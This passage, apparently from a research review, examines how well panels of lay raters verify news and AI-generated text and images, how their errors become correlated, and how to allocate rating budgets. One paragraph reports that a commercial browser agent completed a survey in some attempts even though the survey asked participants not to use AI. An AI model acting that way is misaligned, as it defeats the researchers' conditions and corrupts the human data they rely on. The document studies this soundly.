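Four or five people who search can probably stand in for one journalist, but the claim that about fifteen can replace three depends heavily on which articles were in the set. When Resnick and colleagues resampled the articles, the number of searching raters needed to match one journalist stayed between 2.5 and 4.6 in 95% of the samples. The number needed to match three journalists ranged from 8 to 53.

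A single rater did about as well after reading links other people had found as after searching alone, but panels did better when each member searched alone. A single rater's judgments correlated with a journalist's at 0.521 after individual research and at 0.524 after reviewing the shared links. With panels of five, individual research did better in 98.4% of the resampled sets.

The reason lies in how much the raters agreed with each other. Two raters' scores for the same article correlated at 0.458 when both had searched and at 0.510 when both had seen the shared links. As a panel grows, its correlation with a journalist approaches

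(one rater's correlation with the journalist) / √(two raters' correlation with each other)

This limit is about 0.71 with no research, 0.77 with individual research and 0.73 with collective research. The shared links made raters agree more with each other but no more with the journalists, so averaging their ratings cancelled out less error. Resnick and colleagues suspect that seeing the same links led raters to make the same errors. They expect a mixture of the two methods to work best, in which people search for themselves and then see what others with different politics have found.

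Searching may have seemed to help partly because the raters who did it were more diligent to begin with. The instructions for individual research were harder, and only 28% of the people assigned to that condition passed the qualification, compared with 41% of those assigned to no research. If diligence explains part of the improvement, a screening test might deliver some of it at a lower cost.

### Why fresh news gave a worse result

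Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*, using ratings collected within three days of an article's publication. According to Resnick and colleagues, who reused many of the articles, the majority vote of 25 random people matched the journalists' majority on 62% of 135 articles, while a single journalist matched it on 69%.

The gap is about nine articles. If the panel and the journalist both had a true accuracy of 65%, chance could still move each result up to eight points from that figure, so the study does not firmly establish that the journalist was better.

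The scoring also differed. Godel and colleagues compared the lay panel with the majority of all their journalists, but each journalist with the majority of the others, and counted a tie as "not misinformation". A smaller group gives a noisier majority, which would lower a single journalist's score, but the rule for ties may have raised it. Resnick and colleagues could not tell which effect was larger.

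The choice of articles may also matter. The published analysis by Godel and colleagues left out mainstream outlets and kept stories from low-quality sites. Resnick and colleagues looked separately at 98 of these stories, which were hard for everybody to judge. Even two journalists' ratings correlated at only 0.47. Lay raters who did no research needed a panel of 16.49 to equal one journalist, about twice the usual number, so a panel of 25 would have had only a small advantage. But raters who searched needed just 3.86, and nineteen of them outperformed three journalists. So hard articles alone don't explain why a lay panel would lose to one journalist, at least if its members search.

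The second study could not remove the difference in timing. Its lay raters saw the same stories between three weeks and almost four months after publication, when a search was more likely to turn up a correction or a fact-check. Three days after publication, there may be neither to find, so a journalist's background knowledge counts for more. This seems the most plausible explanation for any real gap, but Resnick and colleagues did not vary the timing, so it remains a conjecture. Raters checking a false claim that a chatbot has just made up would face the same problem, because nobody has written a page refuting it.

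### AI-generated text and images

Results for news articles only partly apply to AI output. In the study by Jain and colleagues, majority voting raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points for sentences written by Gemini. For images, the outcome depends almost entirely on which model produced them.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) studied photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs and used six image generators to make one counterpart each to every photograph, for a total of 1,200 synthetic images. 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten synthetic images. The researchers knew where every image came from, so they didn't need experts to supply the reference answers.

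Leaving out the 5.4% of responses that were "unsure", people were right 64.8% of the time. They wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and missed 34.6% of the synthetic ones. The share of synthetic images they caught varied widely by generator:

| Image generator | Synthetic images caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% |
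| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% |

By the jury theorem, if nine raters with these detection rates erred independently and all images from one generator were equally hard, their majority would catch about 99% of the Hunyuan images but only 46% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An estimate based only on the overall accuracy of 64.8% would put the majority right about 82% of the time, which is far too high for the Gemini images, the most useful ones to a forger.

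Tan and colleagues do not report the accuracy of panels. Their figures imply that, for 25.6% of the images, most of the human judgements were wrong, but this is not a fair measure of a panel. Participants made 1,308 decided judgements on 1,200 synthetic images, so the "majority" for a synthetic image was often one person.

People did worst on real receipts, declaring 51.3% of them synthetic, often because of creases or warped paper, which are normal on a printed receipt. Adding raters with the same wrong idea of what a forgery looks like would lead a panel to reject slightly more real receipts. Tan and colleagues recommend training people to recognise the ordinary flaws of photographs, since telling them to look harder for faults would probably make this error worse.

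Slower judgements were less accurate. The fastest fifth, with a median of 12 seconds, were 72.0% accurate, compared with 60.6% for the slowest fifth, with a median of about two minutes. People presumably spent longer on images they couldn't decide about. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy, which rose from about 30% at the second-lowest of seven confidence levels to 82% at the highest. A panel could give confident votes more weight, although Tan and colleagues did not test this. Nearly all the participants' written reasons were in Chinese, so the exact rates may not hold for people elsewhere.

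Pooling has a clearer effect when the task is to interpret AI-written text. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far chatbots shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe. Two AI raters estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each answer supported a given claim. As a check, participants recruited through Prolific also judged a sample of the answers, giving 673 estimates for 147 answers, or about 4.6 each. One person's estimate correlated with the AI raters' consensus at 0.54, and the median of several people's estimates at 0.77.

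Pooling helped less on a related task, in which people judged how strongly the user's own message leaned towards the claim. Single estimates already correlated at 0.76, and the medians reached 0.83. Botas and colleagues consider this task easier, and the single estimates had less noise for the median to remove.

Both tasks compared people's ratings with a consensus of AI raters about what a text expresses, and nobody checked whether the claims were true. If people and AI raters misread a cautious sentence in the same way, the correlation goes up. The rise in correlation from 0.54 to 0.77 therefore shows that pooling removes individual noise, but not how much more accurate the medians were.

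### Experts disagree too

The experts in these studies often disagreed. In Allen and colleagues' study, three fact-checkers labelled each article "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Replacing one fact-checker could have changed the reference answer for many of the articles with a two-to-one split. The fact-checkers' scores correlated at 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on the rest.

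Fact-checkers do not seem to disagree out of carelessness. Allen and colleagues had the fact-checkers discuss their disagreements during a trial round and found that both sides had real reasons. An article can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what a reader needs to know, and two competent people may weigh that omission differently. One of the four journalists in Resnick and colleagues' study reported not having enough information to judge 54 of the articles.

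Such disagreement limits how well any panel can score. If two journalists' ratings correlate at 0.65, the average rating from an unlimited number of similar journalists would correlate with another journalist's ratings at √0.65, or about 0.81. Eighteen lay raters who had searched reached 0.74, about 0.07 below that limit. Averaging several experts' scores gives a steadier reference. On the Facebook articles, the three fact-checkers' average scores correlated at 0.81 with the four journalists' average scores, well above the correlation between a typical pair of experts.

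Different professions also apply different standards. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 49 journalism students and 26 freelance workers rated the credibility of 50 articles about climate and the environment. Three journalists and three climate scientists rated the same articles. The average of about 15 lay ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the journalists' ratings but only 0.7 with the scientists' ratings.

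When Bhuiyan and colleagues asked the experts to explain their ratings, the scientists stressed evidence and accuracy, while the journalists stressed the publication's reputation, which is probably easier for lay raters to judge. Someone who tested this panel only against journalists would call it excellent, and might then use it on reports of new scientific findings, where the scientists' standard matters and the panel does much worse by it.

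Experts may also share a political leaning. In Resnick and colleagues' individual research condition, matching one journalist took 2.13 liberal raters but 5.48 conservative ones. The liberals in the sample may have been better at the task, or they may have had the same biases as the journalists. The researchers could not separate the two explanations because they had no measure of truth apart from the journalists' ratings.

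Agreement with experts is therefore an imperfect measure of a lay panel's accuracy. For many AI-generated claims, a better test is to hide items with known answers among those the panel rates, as Huang and colleagues did with their specialists.

### When lay panels do well and when they do badly

Lay panels do best when the evidence is easy to find and its meaning is not in political dispute. On the 109 political articles in the Facebook set, research hardly brought raters' judgments closer to the journalists'. One rater correlated with a journalist at 0.42 without research and at 0.43 with it, and the number of raters needed to match one journalist fell only from 5.77 to 5.19. Research did bring liberals and conservatives closer together, raising the correlation between their average ratings from 0.69 to 0.81. A drop in partisan disagreement is therefore not in itself proof that a panel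 has become more accurate.

A large panel does not need only the best raters. Allen and colleagues found that people who knew more about politics or thought more analytically agreed more with the fact-checkers. But panels of 26 drawn only from the better half did not do significantly better than mixed panels, because at that size the weaker raters' random errors largely cancel out. Selecting raters did help small panels, roughly halving the number of raters needed to agree with the fact-checkers as much as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

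Even the mixed panels were not random members of the public. Resnick and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a quiz on the instructions or answered fewer than two of four political questions correctly, and 59% of the remaining raters had at least a bachelor's degree. The raters also had to predict other people's opinions, and knew they would be disqualified if their predictions were too far off. A platform that skips such checks will probably get worse ratings.

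The choice of items also affects the results. Allen and colleagues' panels did substantially better on headlines that researchers had picked for an earlier study than on the Facebook articles, so tests with hand-picked examples probably overstate how well a panel would do in practice. The Facebook articles may also be a biased sample, since Allen and colleagues could not inspect how the company chose them.

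None of these experiments tested panels against people trying to manipulate them. *A Modest Ox*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on the study by Allen and colleagues, objects that judging news differs from the classic example of crowd wisdom, in which fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox, because people design false stories to be believed. Resnick and colleagues warn that if platforms came to rely on raters who search for evidence online, propagandists could plant pages of false evidence and push them up the search results.

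Attackers can also join the panel. In the studies of news articles, the researchers chose the items people rated, which makes it hard for a group to flood one item with votes. Allen et al. and Resnick et al. both see more danger in letting raters choose their own items, as Twitter did in Birdwatch, which later became Community Notes.

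## Why do human raters err together, and what reduces it?

Raters make the same mistakes when they see each other's answers, share a political outlook, read the same evidence or follow the same instructions. More recently, several raters may also consult the same AI model. Hiding earlier votes takes almost no effort and keeps raters from copying each other, although some kinds of discussion make groups more accurate. The effects of shared evidence and shared AI tools are harder to reduce.

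### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) seated 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, in sessions of twelve. Each student made five estimates of each of six quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Between estimates they saw the average of all twelve answers, every individual answer, or nothing. Payment depended only on accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

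Students who saw other answers moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. An identity shows how both can happen:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

Individual error is the squared distance between each person's estimate and the truth, averaged over the group. Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates around that average.

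Suppose a summary deserves a score of 5, and three raters give it 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4, so the collective squared error is 1. The diversity, or variance of their scores, is 2.67, and the average individual squared error is 3.67. The raters then see each other's scores and change their own to 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The average individual error drops to 1.17, but only because the diversity has dropped to 0.17. The panel's average is still 4, so its collective error is still 1, and the correct score is no longer within the range of the raters' scores.

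Lorenz and colleagues found this shift. When students saw others' answers, about one fewer of the twelve estimates erred in the less common direction, whether that was too high or too low. The students also became more confident. Close agreement and high confidence are therefore poor evidence of accuracy once raters have seen each other's answers. The damage was smaller on easier questions.

Votes on websites show a similar effect. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news site. Adding a positive vote at the start made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Negative votes had no such lasting effect because other users corrected them. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News, and herding appeared in comments on politics, business,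 and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news.

The experiment does not measure accuracy, because comments have no reference answer. But random assignment rules out better comments as the cause of the 25% increase. Part of the increase came from more people voting, which would not happen on a panel of fixed size.

Even so, an effect of this size could matter for verification. Suppose 40% of raters would accept a false claim. A majority of five independent raters would then accept it 32% of the time. If an early "true" vote made each rater 32% more likely to accept the claim, each rater's chance of accepting it would rise from 40% to 53%, and the chance that a majority accepts it would rise to 55%.

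### Shared politics, evidence and instructions

Resnick and colleagues use the term *offset* for the bias that a group of raters shares, which averaging within the group cannot remove. Political groups can have different offsets. After raters searched for evidence, the average scores of two random groups of eighteen correlated at 0.94, while those of eighteen liberals and eighteen conservatives correlated at 0.88. This small gap understates how much the two sides differ on political topics. Before any research, their average scores correlated at 0.90 on non-political articles from the Facebook set and at only 0.69 on political ones.

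An offset can also arise because one group knows more about a subject or reads different newspapers.

Shared evidence can lead people to make the same mistakes even if they have nothing else in common. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, raters who reviewed the same links agreed with each other more than raters who had searched for themselves did, but the two groups agreed with journalists about equally well. Panels that reviewed the same links therefore gained less from averaging. Dietrich and List give a similar example of jurors who all see the same misleading hair.

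Instructions and training also make raters more alike, and it is hard to tell whether they then agree because they share skills or because they share errors. The four journalists in that study agreed with each other more than lay raters who had searched did, probably partly because journalists make fewer random mistakes. But all four had just completed the same fellowship and may have learned to distrust the same things.

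The wording of a task can shift every rater's judgment in the same direction. After pilot tests, Resnick and colleagues asked raters how misleading an article was instead of how true it was. They asked separately how much harm it could do, because they feared that some raters would otherwise judge trivial falsehoods less severely. If instructions tell raters to reject any claim without a citation, the whole panel will reject true claims that lack one, and the raters' agreement will make these errors look like careful judgments. Resnick and colleagues did not compare wordings, so their results do not show how large the effect of wording is.

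Training may still be worthwhile even though it makes raters more similar. Resnick and colleagues cite a study in which two 75-minute sessions improved how students searched for outside evidence and reasoned about it. Such training helps a panel as long as the advice is right for the items the panel will judge. If raters were wrongly taught that creased paper is a sign of forgery, they would tend to make the same mistakes.

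### Raters who consult AI models

In an early study from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise text. Using a text classifier and keystroke records, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The rate could be lower for other tasks, because chatbots are good at summarising.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured suspected AI use among participants in an ordinary survey about drones and privacy. They surveyed 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

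The figure for Mechanical Turk probably includes other kinds of bad data. Xu and Malkin think some people who reported using AI were clicking at random. Also, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. A panel of five accounts drawn from such a pool might be run by fewer than five people.

The suspected AI answers were more alike than the remaining answers, with an average score of 0.535 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.347. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of them chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist.

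These results concern written answers, and a rater who clicks "true" or "false" has no text to paste. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin tested three commercial models on the same question, and all answered correctly, so many participants had probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. It is therefore still uncertain how often raters take a true-or-false verdict from a chatbot.

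When raters copy answers from the same chatbot, one mistake by the chatbot can become several votes. Suppose that raters working alone are right on 70% of claims and make independent mistakes, while a chatbot is right on 85%. For each claim, every rater has a 40% chance of asking the chatbot and copying its answer. The average rater's accuracy rises to 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.76.

When the chatbot is right, each vote is correct with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. When it is wrong, the probability drops to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, below one half, and adding raters makes the majority worse. Weighting the two cases by 0.85 and 0.15 gives the panel's accuracy:

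| Raters | All work alone | Each has a 40% chance of copying the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.866 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.886 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.850 |

The chatbot makes each rater more accurate and improves a panel of five, but it makes a panel of nine worse. On 1,000 claims, the panel of nine makes about 114 mistakes, about 104 of them on the 150 claims that the chatbot got wrong. Checking each rater separately against reference answers would show that the raters improved, but not that the panel of nine got worse.

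The example understates the panel's accuracy in one respect, because real raters sometimes notice that a chatbot's answer is wrong. It overstates accuracy in another, because raters working alone do not make fully independent mistakes. If the chatbot that raters consult also wrote the claims, it might make the same errors when writing and when advising, and the panel would be least reliable on the false claims it was meant to catch.

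AI agents that operate a web browser could replace the rater entirely. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of them among their participants in 2025, so in February 2026 they asked three commercial agents to fill in the survey. Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity completed it in seven. Agents that finished usually admitted to being AI when asked. The researchers made only ten attempts per setting, and someone determined to cheat could give an agent more careful instructions than theirs.

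### When discussion makes a group more accurate

The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues suggests keeping raters apart, but other experiments found that communication helps. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, studied people who estimated quantities and could see some other participants' estimates. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, in which everyone had the same number of connections, a centralised network, in which one person had far more influence, or a control group. Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks but, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, got worse in the centralised ones.

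Equal connections alone do not improve a group's average. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 130 and 140, for an average of 120. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 105, 125 and 130, and the average is still 120. If the person who guessed 90 moves only a tenth of the way, to 93, while the others move halfway, the average falls to 116. The average improves because the person closest to the truth moves least. If the stubborn person had been badly wrong instead, the average would have moved away from the truth.

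This may explain part of the conflict with Lorenz and colleagues, whose groups were also decentralised. Their collective error did fall slightly when students saw the average, but the researchers suspect that this was a side effect of the questions they chose. The typical guess was too low, and a few huge guesses put the ordinary average well above most students' answers, so moving towards the average happened to move students towards the truth.

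Whether a dominant person harms the group's accuracy also depends on the members' first estimates. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When a few wild guesses distorted the average, groups with more concentrated influence tended to do better, since one person's opinion is unlikely to be among the wildest. When the guesses were spread evenly, equal influence worked better. Wild guesses are a risk when people estimate quantities such as crime figures, but not when they give scores from 1 to 7, so panels that rate AI output should probably keep influence equal.

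Face-to-face discussion gave larger gains. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Each person first answered alone in 20 seconds. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to half of the questions, after which everyone answered alone again.

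Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave 49.2% less error than averaging the first answers of 1,400 people. A second chance to think does not explain this, because answers improved by less than 3% on questions the groups had not discussed. None of seven simple rules for combining the first answers, such as taking the median or trusting the most confident person, matched the groups' accuracy. When the experiment was repeated with 100 people, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

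The gain appeared only with three or more groups. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent answers, and two groups' answers were no more accurate than the average of ten. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but moved the groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors could still cancel. Averaging answers from people in different groups, rather than from everyone in the same few groups, reduced the error by a further 26%.

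This is a reason for a panel of five checking one claim not to discuss it. Discussion would take extra time and return one verdict that is probably no better than five private votes combined. Twenty raters could gain more by splitting into four groups for discussion. The experiment covered only four discussed questions, all about quantities, and errors have less room to cancel on a true-or-false claim.

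Discussion also seems to do little to correct errors on claims that fool most people. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes experiments in which people answered questions, saw anonymous information about others' answers, and could revise their own. Final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to start with a confident wrong answer. Most of the learning occurred among people who had admitted to being undecided. A panel has few such people when most of its members confidently believe a myth.

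Political bias has a mixed effect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)* cites a 2019 study by Becker and others in which social influence raised accuracy and reduced polarisation despite political bias. It also cites Baccini and others, who found that the outcome depends on how strong the bias is and that small groups are more likely than large ones to reach the truth.

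Communication is most likely to help when raters have equal influence, when the better-informed raters stick to their judgments, and when raters exchange reasons as well as verdicts. Splitting a large panel into separate groups also helps. Showing raters a running vote total meets few of these conditions.

### Keeping mistakes separate

Hiding earlier votes until a rater has submitted her own is the easiest remedy to justify. In the control condition of Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, students saw nobody else's answers, and the diversity of their estimates hardly changed over five rounds. Private voting also preserves a record of what people thought before any discussion. However, raters who vote privately can still make the same error if they all consult the same web page.

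Recruiting raters with different viewpoints reduces a panel's error when their biases run in different directions. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 7, liberals score an article 0.6 points too low and conservatives 0.6 points too high, and that each rater's independent noise has a variance of 1.44. Averaging six raters from one side gives an expected squared error of 0.36 + 1.44/6 = 0.60. With three from each side, the biases cancel and the expected squared error is 0.24.

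If liberals had no offset and conservatives scored 1.2 points too high, the result would be reversed. The balanced panel would have an error of 0.60, and six liberals alone would have an error of 0.24. Agreement with journalists in Resnick and colleagues' study followed this second pattern. After individual research, about seven liberals matched three journalists, whereas a mixed panel needed about fifteen people. But this doesn't justify recruiting only liberals, since the journalists may have shared the liberals' offset. A balanced panel protects against choosing the wrong group when nobody knows which is right, but it loses some accuracy when one group is right.

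Showing raters different evidence could bring a larger gain. In the earlier example, a web page points to the truth for 90% of claims, and each rater reads it correctly with probability 0.8. When nine raters share one page, their majority verdict is right 88% of the time. This rises to 91% if they are split into three groups of three, each with a separate page, and to 94% if each rater has a separate page.

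These figures hold only if the pages are wrong independently, but websites often repeat each other. Nine articles based on one mistaken press release count as one source. Whoever assigns evidence to raters should therefore look for different origins, such as an official record, a scientific paper and a local newspaper, not just different web addresses. Resnick and colleagues suggest letting raters search first and then showing them what others found, which would keep some of this variety while helping raters who found nothing.

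The measures Xu and Malkin tried against AI use had uneven results. On Prolific, suspected AI use was 0% among participants who first read a request to answer without AI and 8% among those who did not. The difference was four people out of fifty, which could be chance. When copy and paste were disabled on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still probably used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Asking participants afterwards did not help on Prolific, where they all denied having used AI.

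Asking raters not to use chatbots is easy, and choosing a better recruitment platform seems to matter more than any technical barrier. Where raters are likely to use AI anyway, the organizers could ask for a link or a quoted passage with each verdict. This would make raters look at a source that the chatbot did not write, though it would not reveal who had used one.

### The "surprisingly popular" rule

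All of these remedies are meant to prevent shared mistakes. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed an aggregation rule that can sometimes recover the truth even when most raters have made the same mistake. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. The verdict is the answer that is more popular than raters predicted.

Consider the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is false, since the capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is the city that most people have heard of. Suppose 100 raters respond as follows:

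| Answer | Raters | Share they expect to say "true" |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 83% |
| False | 40 | 71% |

A majority vote returns "true". The average prediction is (60 × 83 + 40 × 71) / 100, or about 78% for "true" and 22% for "false". Because 40% actually said "false", that answer is surprisingly popular, and the rule correctly returns "false".

The rule works because raters know how people tend to answer. Suppose they all know that 90% of people say "true" to a claim like this when it is true, and 60% do when it is false. A rater who is unsure whether the claim is true will predict a share between 60% and 90%, so the average prediction also falls in that range. The actual share is therefore below the average prediction if the claim is false and above it if the claim is true. The predictions in the table are those of raters who initially think such a claim is 70% likely to be true and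 then adjust for their own answer.

The informed minority doesn't have to be large or especially confident, but its members must expect enough people to disagree with them. If the 40 people who said "false" thought the answer was obvious and expected only 20% to say "true", the average prediction would drop to 58%. The actual share of 60% would exceed that, so the rule would wrongly choose "true". In this example, the rule works only if the minority expects more than about a quarter of people to say "true".

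The rule is also less reliable with small panels, because one or two votes change the shares so much. If nine raters voted and predicted in the same way, the rule would catch 93% of false claims like this one, compared with 27% for a majority vote. But it would also reject 23% of the true ones, which a majority vote would almost never do. With 100 raters, both kinds of mistake would be rare.

Collecting predictions is practical, since the raters in Resnick and colleagues' study made similar ones. The harder condition is that somebody on the panel must know both the truth and how common the mistake is. This is plausible for old myths and familiar confusions, but much less so for a false detail that a chatbot has just made up, because even a rater who finds the error has little basis for predicting how many others will miss it.

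## How many outputs can a fixed pool of raters check?

The number of items a pool of raters can check is the number of ratings it can give, divided by the number of ratings each item gets. The share of all output that receives a verdict, called coverage, is

coverage = ratings available / (ratings per item × items produced)

Suppose a pool of raters can give 10,000 ratings a day. At the 25.2 ratings per hour that Jain and colleagues recorded, this takes about 400 hours of work, or fifty people working eight hours each. If each item needs ten ratings, the pool can check 1,000 items a day. For an AI system that produces 100,000 items a day, that is 1% of the output, and checking all of it would take about 5,000 people.

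The simplest way to raise coverage is to collect fewer ratings per item. The next table assumes that one in five of the 100,000 claims is false, that the pool picks claims at random, and that raters are independent with p = 0.7.

| Ratings per claim | Claims checked | False claims caught | True claims wrongly rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 | 37% |
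| 5 | 2,000 | 335 | 261 | 56% |
| 9 | 1,111 | 200 | 88 | 70% |

Single ratings catch the most false claims, though still only 7% of the 20,000, and nearly two-thirds of the rejections are wrong. That may be acceptable if someone else reviews each rejected claim, but it is much less acceptable if the claim is discarded.

### More items or more raters per item?

When a developer only wants to know how often a model is wrong, or which of two models is better, the fraction of outputs that raters check hardly matters. One rating on each of 10,000 randomly chosen claims is enough to estimate the share that raters reject to within about one percentage point, whether the model produced 100,000 claims or 100 million.

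Raters' mistakes distort that share, but predictably if their accuracy is known. With accuracy p = 0.7 and 20% of claims false, raters reject 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38% of claims. Solving the same equation for the share of false claims recovers the 20% from the observed 38%, but widens the margin of error to about 2.5 percentage points.

For averages like this, one rating per item is the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose items differ from one another with variance V, and different raters' scores for the same item vary with variance σ². If R ratings are spread over items with k ratings each, the variance of the overall average is

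(k × V + σ²) / R

Raising k makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged. Extra ratings on the same item reveal nothing about the other items.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, examined a harder case, in which human ratings decide which of two AI models is better. The team, from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, built a simulator from real sets of human ratings, including toxicity labels for social media comments and safety ratings of chatbot conversations. It generated simulated human ratings and answers from two models, one of which was worse by design. According to Google Research, the budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, split in thousands of ways, with one to 500 raters per item. For each split, the team calculated how reliably the test would detect the difference between the models.

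The best split depended on how the test scored the models. One score was accuracy, or how often a model gave the most common human answer. Another was total variation, which compares the distribution of people's answers with the distribution of the model's. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a statistically significant difference and the best number of ratings per item at that budget.

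| Rating task | Scored by accuracy | Scored by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
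| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

One or two raters per item were usually enough for accuracy. The exception was the question with twelve possible answers, probably because one person's choice among twelve is a poor guide to the most common choice. In another simulation, with a total of 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, the better model scored higher on accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, 70% with five and 41% with 100.

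Ten or more raters helped when the score depended on how opinion was divided, since a single rating cannot show whether people split 90 to 10 or 55 to 45. But some of the best-performing allocations in the table look fragile because they cover so few items. With 1,000 ratings in total, 140 per item covers only seven items, and with 250 ratings, 240 per item covers one. This works in a simulation because all the items are drawn from the same fitted distribution, but a developer who tested a chatbot on seven real conversations would learn mostly about those seven. Pandita and colleagues did not validate the results with newly collected ratings, because that would have exceeded their lab's budget.

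Later work from the same line of research supports using even more raters per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the simulation also models each rater's habits from item to item. On one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the opposite with real ratings, where rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of the systems than rating half as many documents twice. That study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test panels of ten.

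These results are consistent if the number of raters needed per item depends on the purpose of the test. One rater per item is usually enough to rank models by how often they are right, while ten or more are needed to learn how people's opinions differ. Neither finding establishes how many raters it takes to judge one particular claim correctly, which still depends on p and on how many mistakes the raters share.

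### Stopping early

A panel voting on each item can save ratings by stopping once the outcome is decided. If the first three of five raters agree, the last two cannot change the result. With p = 0.7, a five-person vote ends after three ratings in 37% of cases, after four in 37% and after five in 26%. The average is 3.9 ratings, and accuracy is still 0.837.

A better rule is to stop when one answer leads by two votes. This is the same as asking raters in pairs until a pair agrees, because the votes of a pair that disagrees cancel out. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so a pair agrees 58% of the time. The accuracy is therefore 0.49/0.58 = 0.845, and the average number of ratings is 2/0.58 = 3.45.

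| Rule, with p = 0.7 | Accuracy | Average ratings | Verdicts from 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ratings every time | 0.837 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Five-person vote, stopped once decided | 0.837 | 3.9 | 2,568 |
| Stop at a lead of two | 0.845 | 3.45 | 2,900 |
| Nine ratings every time | 0.901 | 9 | 1,111 |
| Stop at a lead of three | 0.927 | 6.4 | 1,561 |

The rule uses fewer ratings on easy items and more on contested ones. It stops at a set lead because, for independent raters of equal accuracy, the odds that the leading answer is correct depend only on the size of its lead. At 70% accuracy, results of 2 to 0 and 7 to 5 both favour the leading answer by (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1.

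The saving is larger when one answer is more likely from the start. Suppose again that four in five claims are true. A single vote for "true" makes a claim about 90% likely to be true, but after a single vote for "false" the claim is still more likely true than false. The panel could therefore accept a claim as soon as "true" leads by one vote and reject it only when "false" leads by three. On 1,000 claims, this rule is right 88.1% of the time, the same as collecting five votes and requiring four to reject. It catches 118 of the 200 false claims instead of 106, but wrongly rejects 37 true ones instead of 25. It needs an average of only 2.3 ratings per claim instead of five, so 10,000 ratings would cover more than 4,300 claims.

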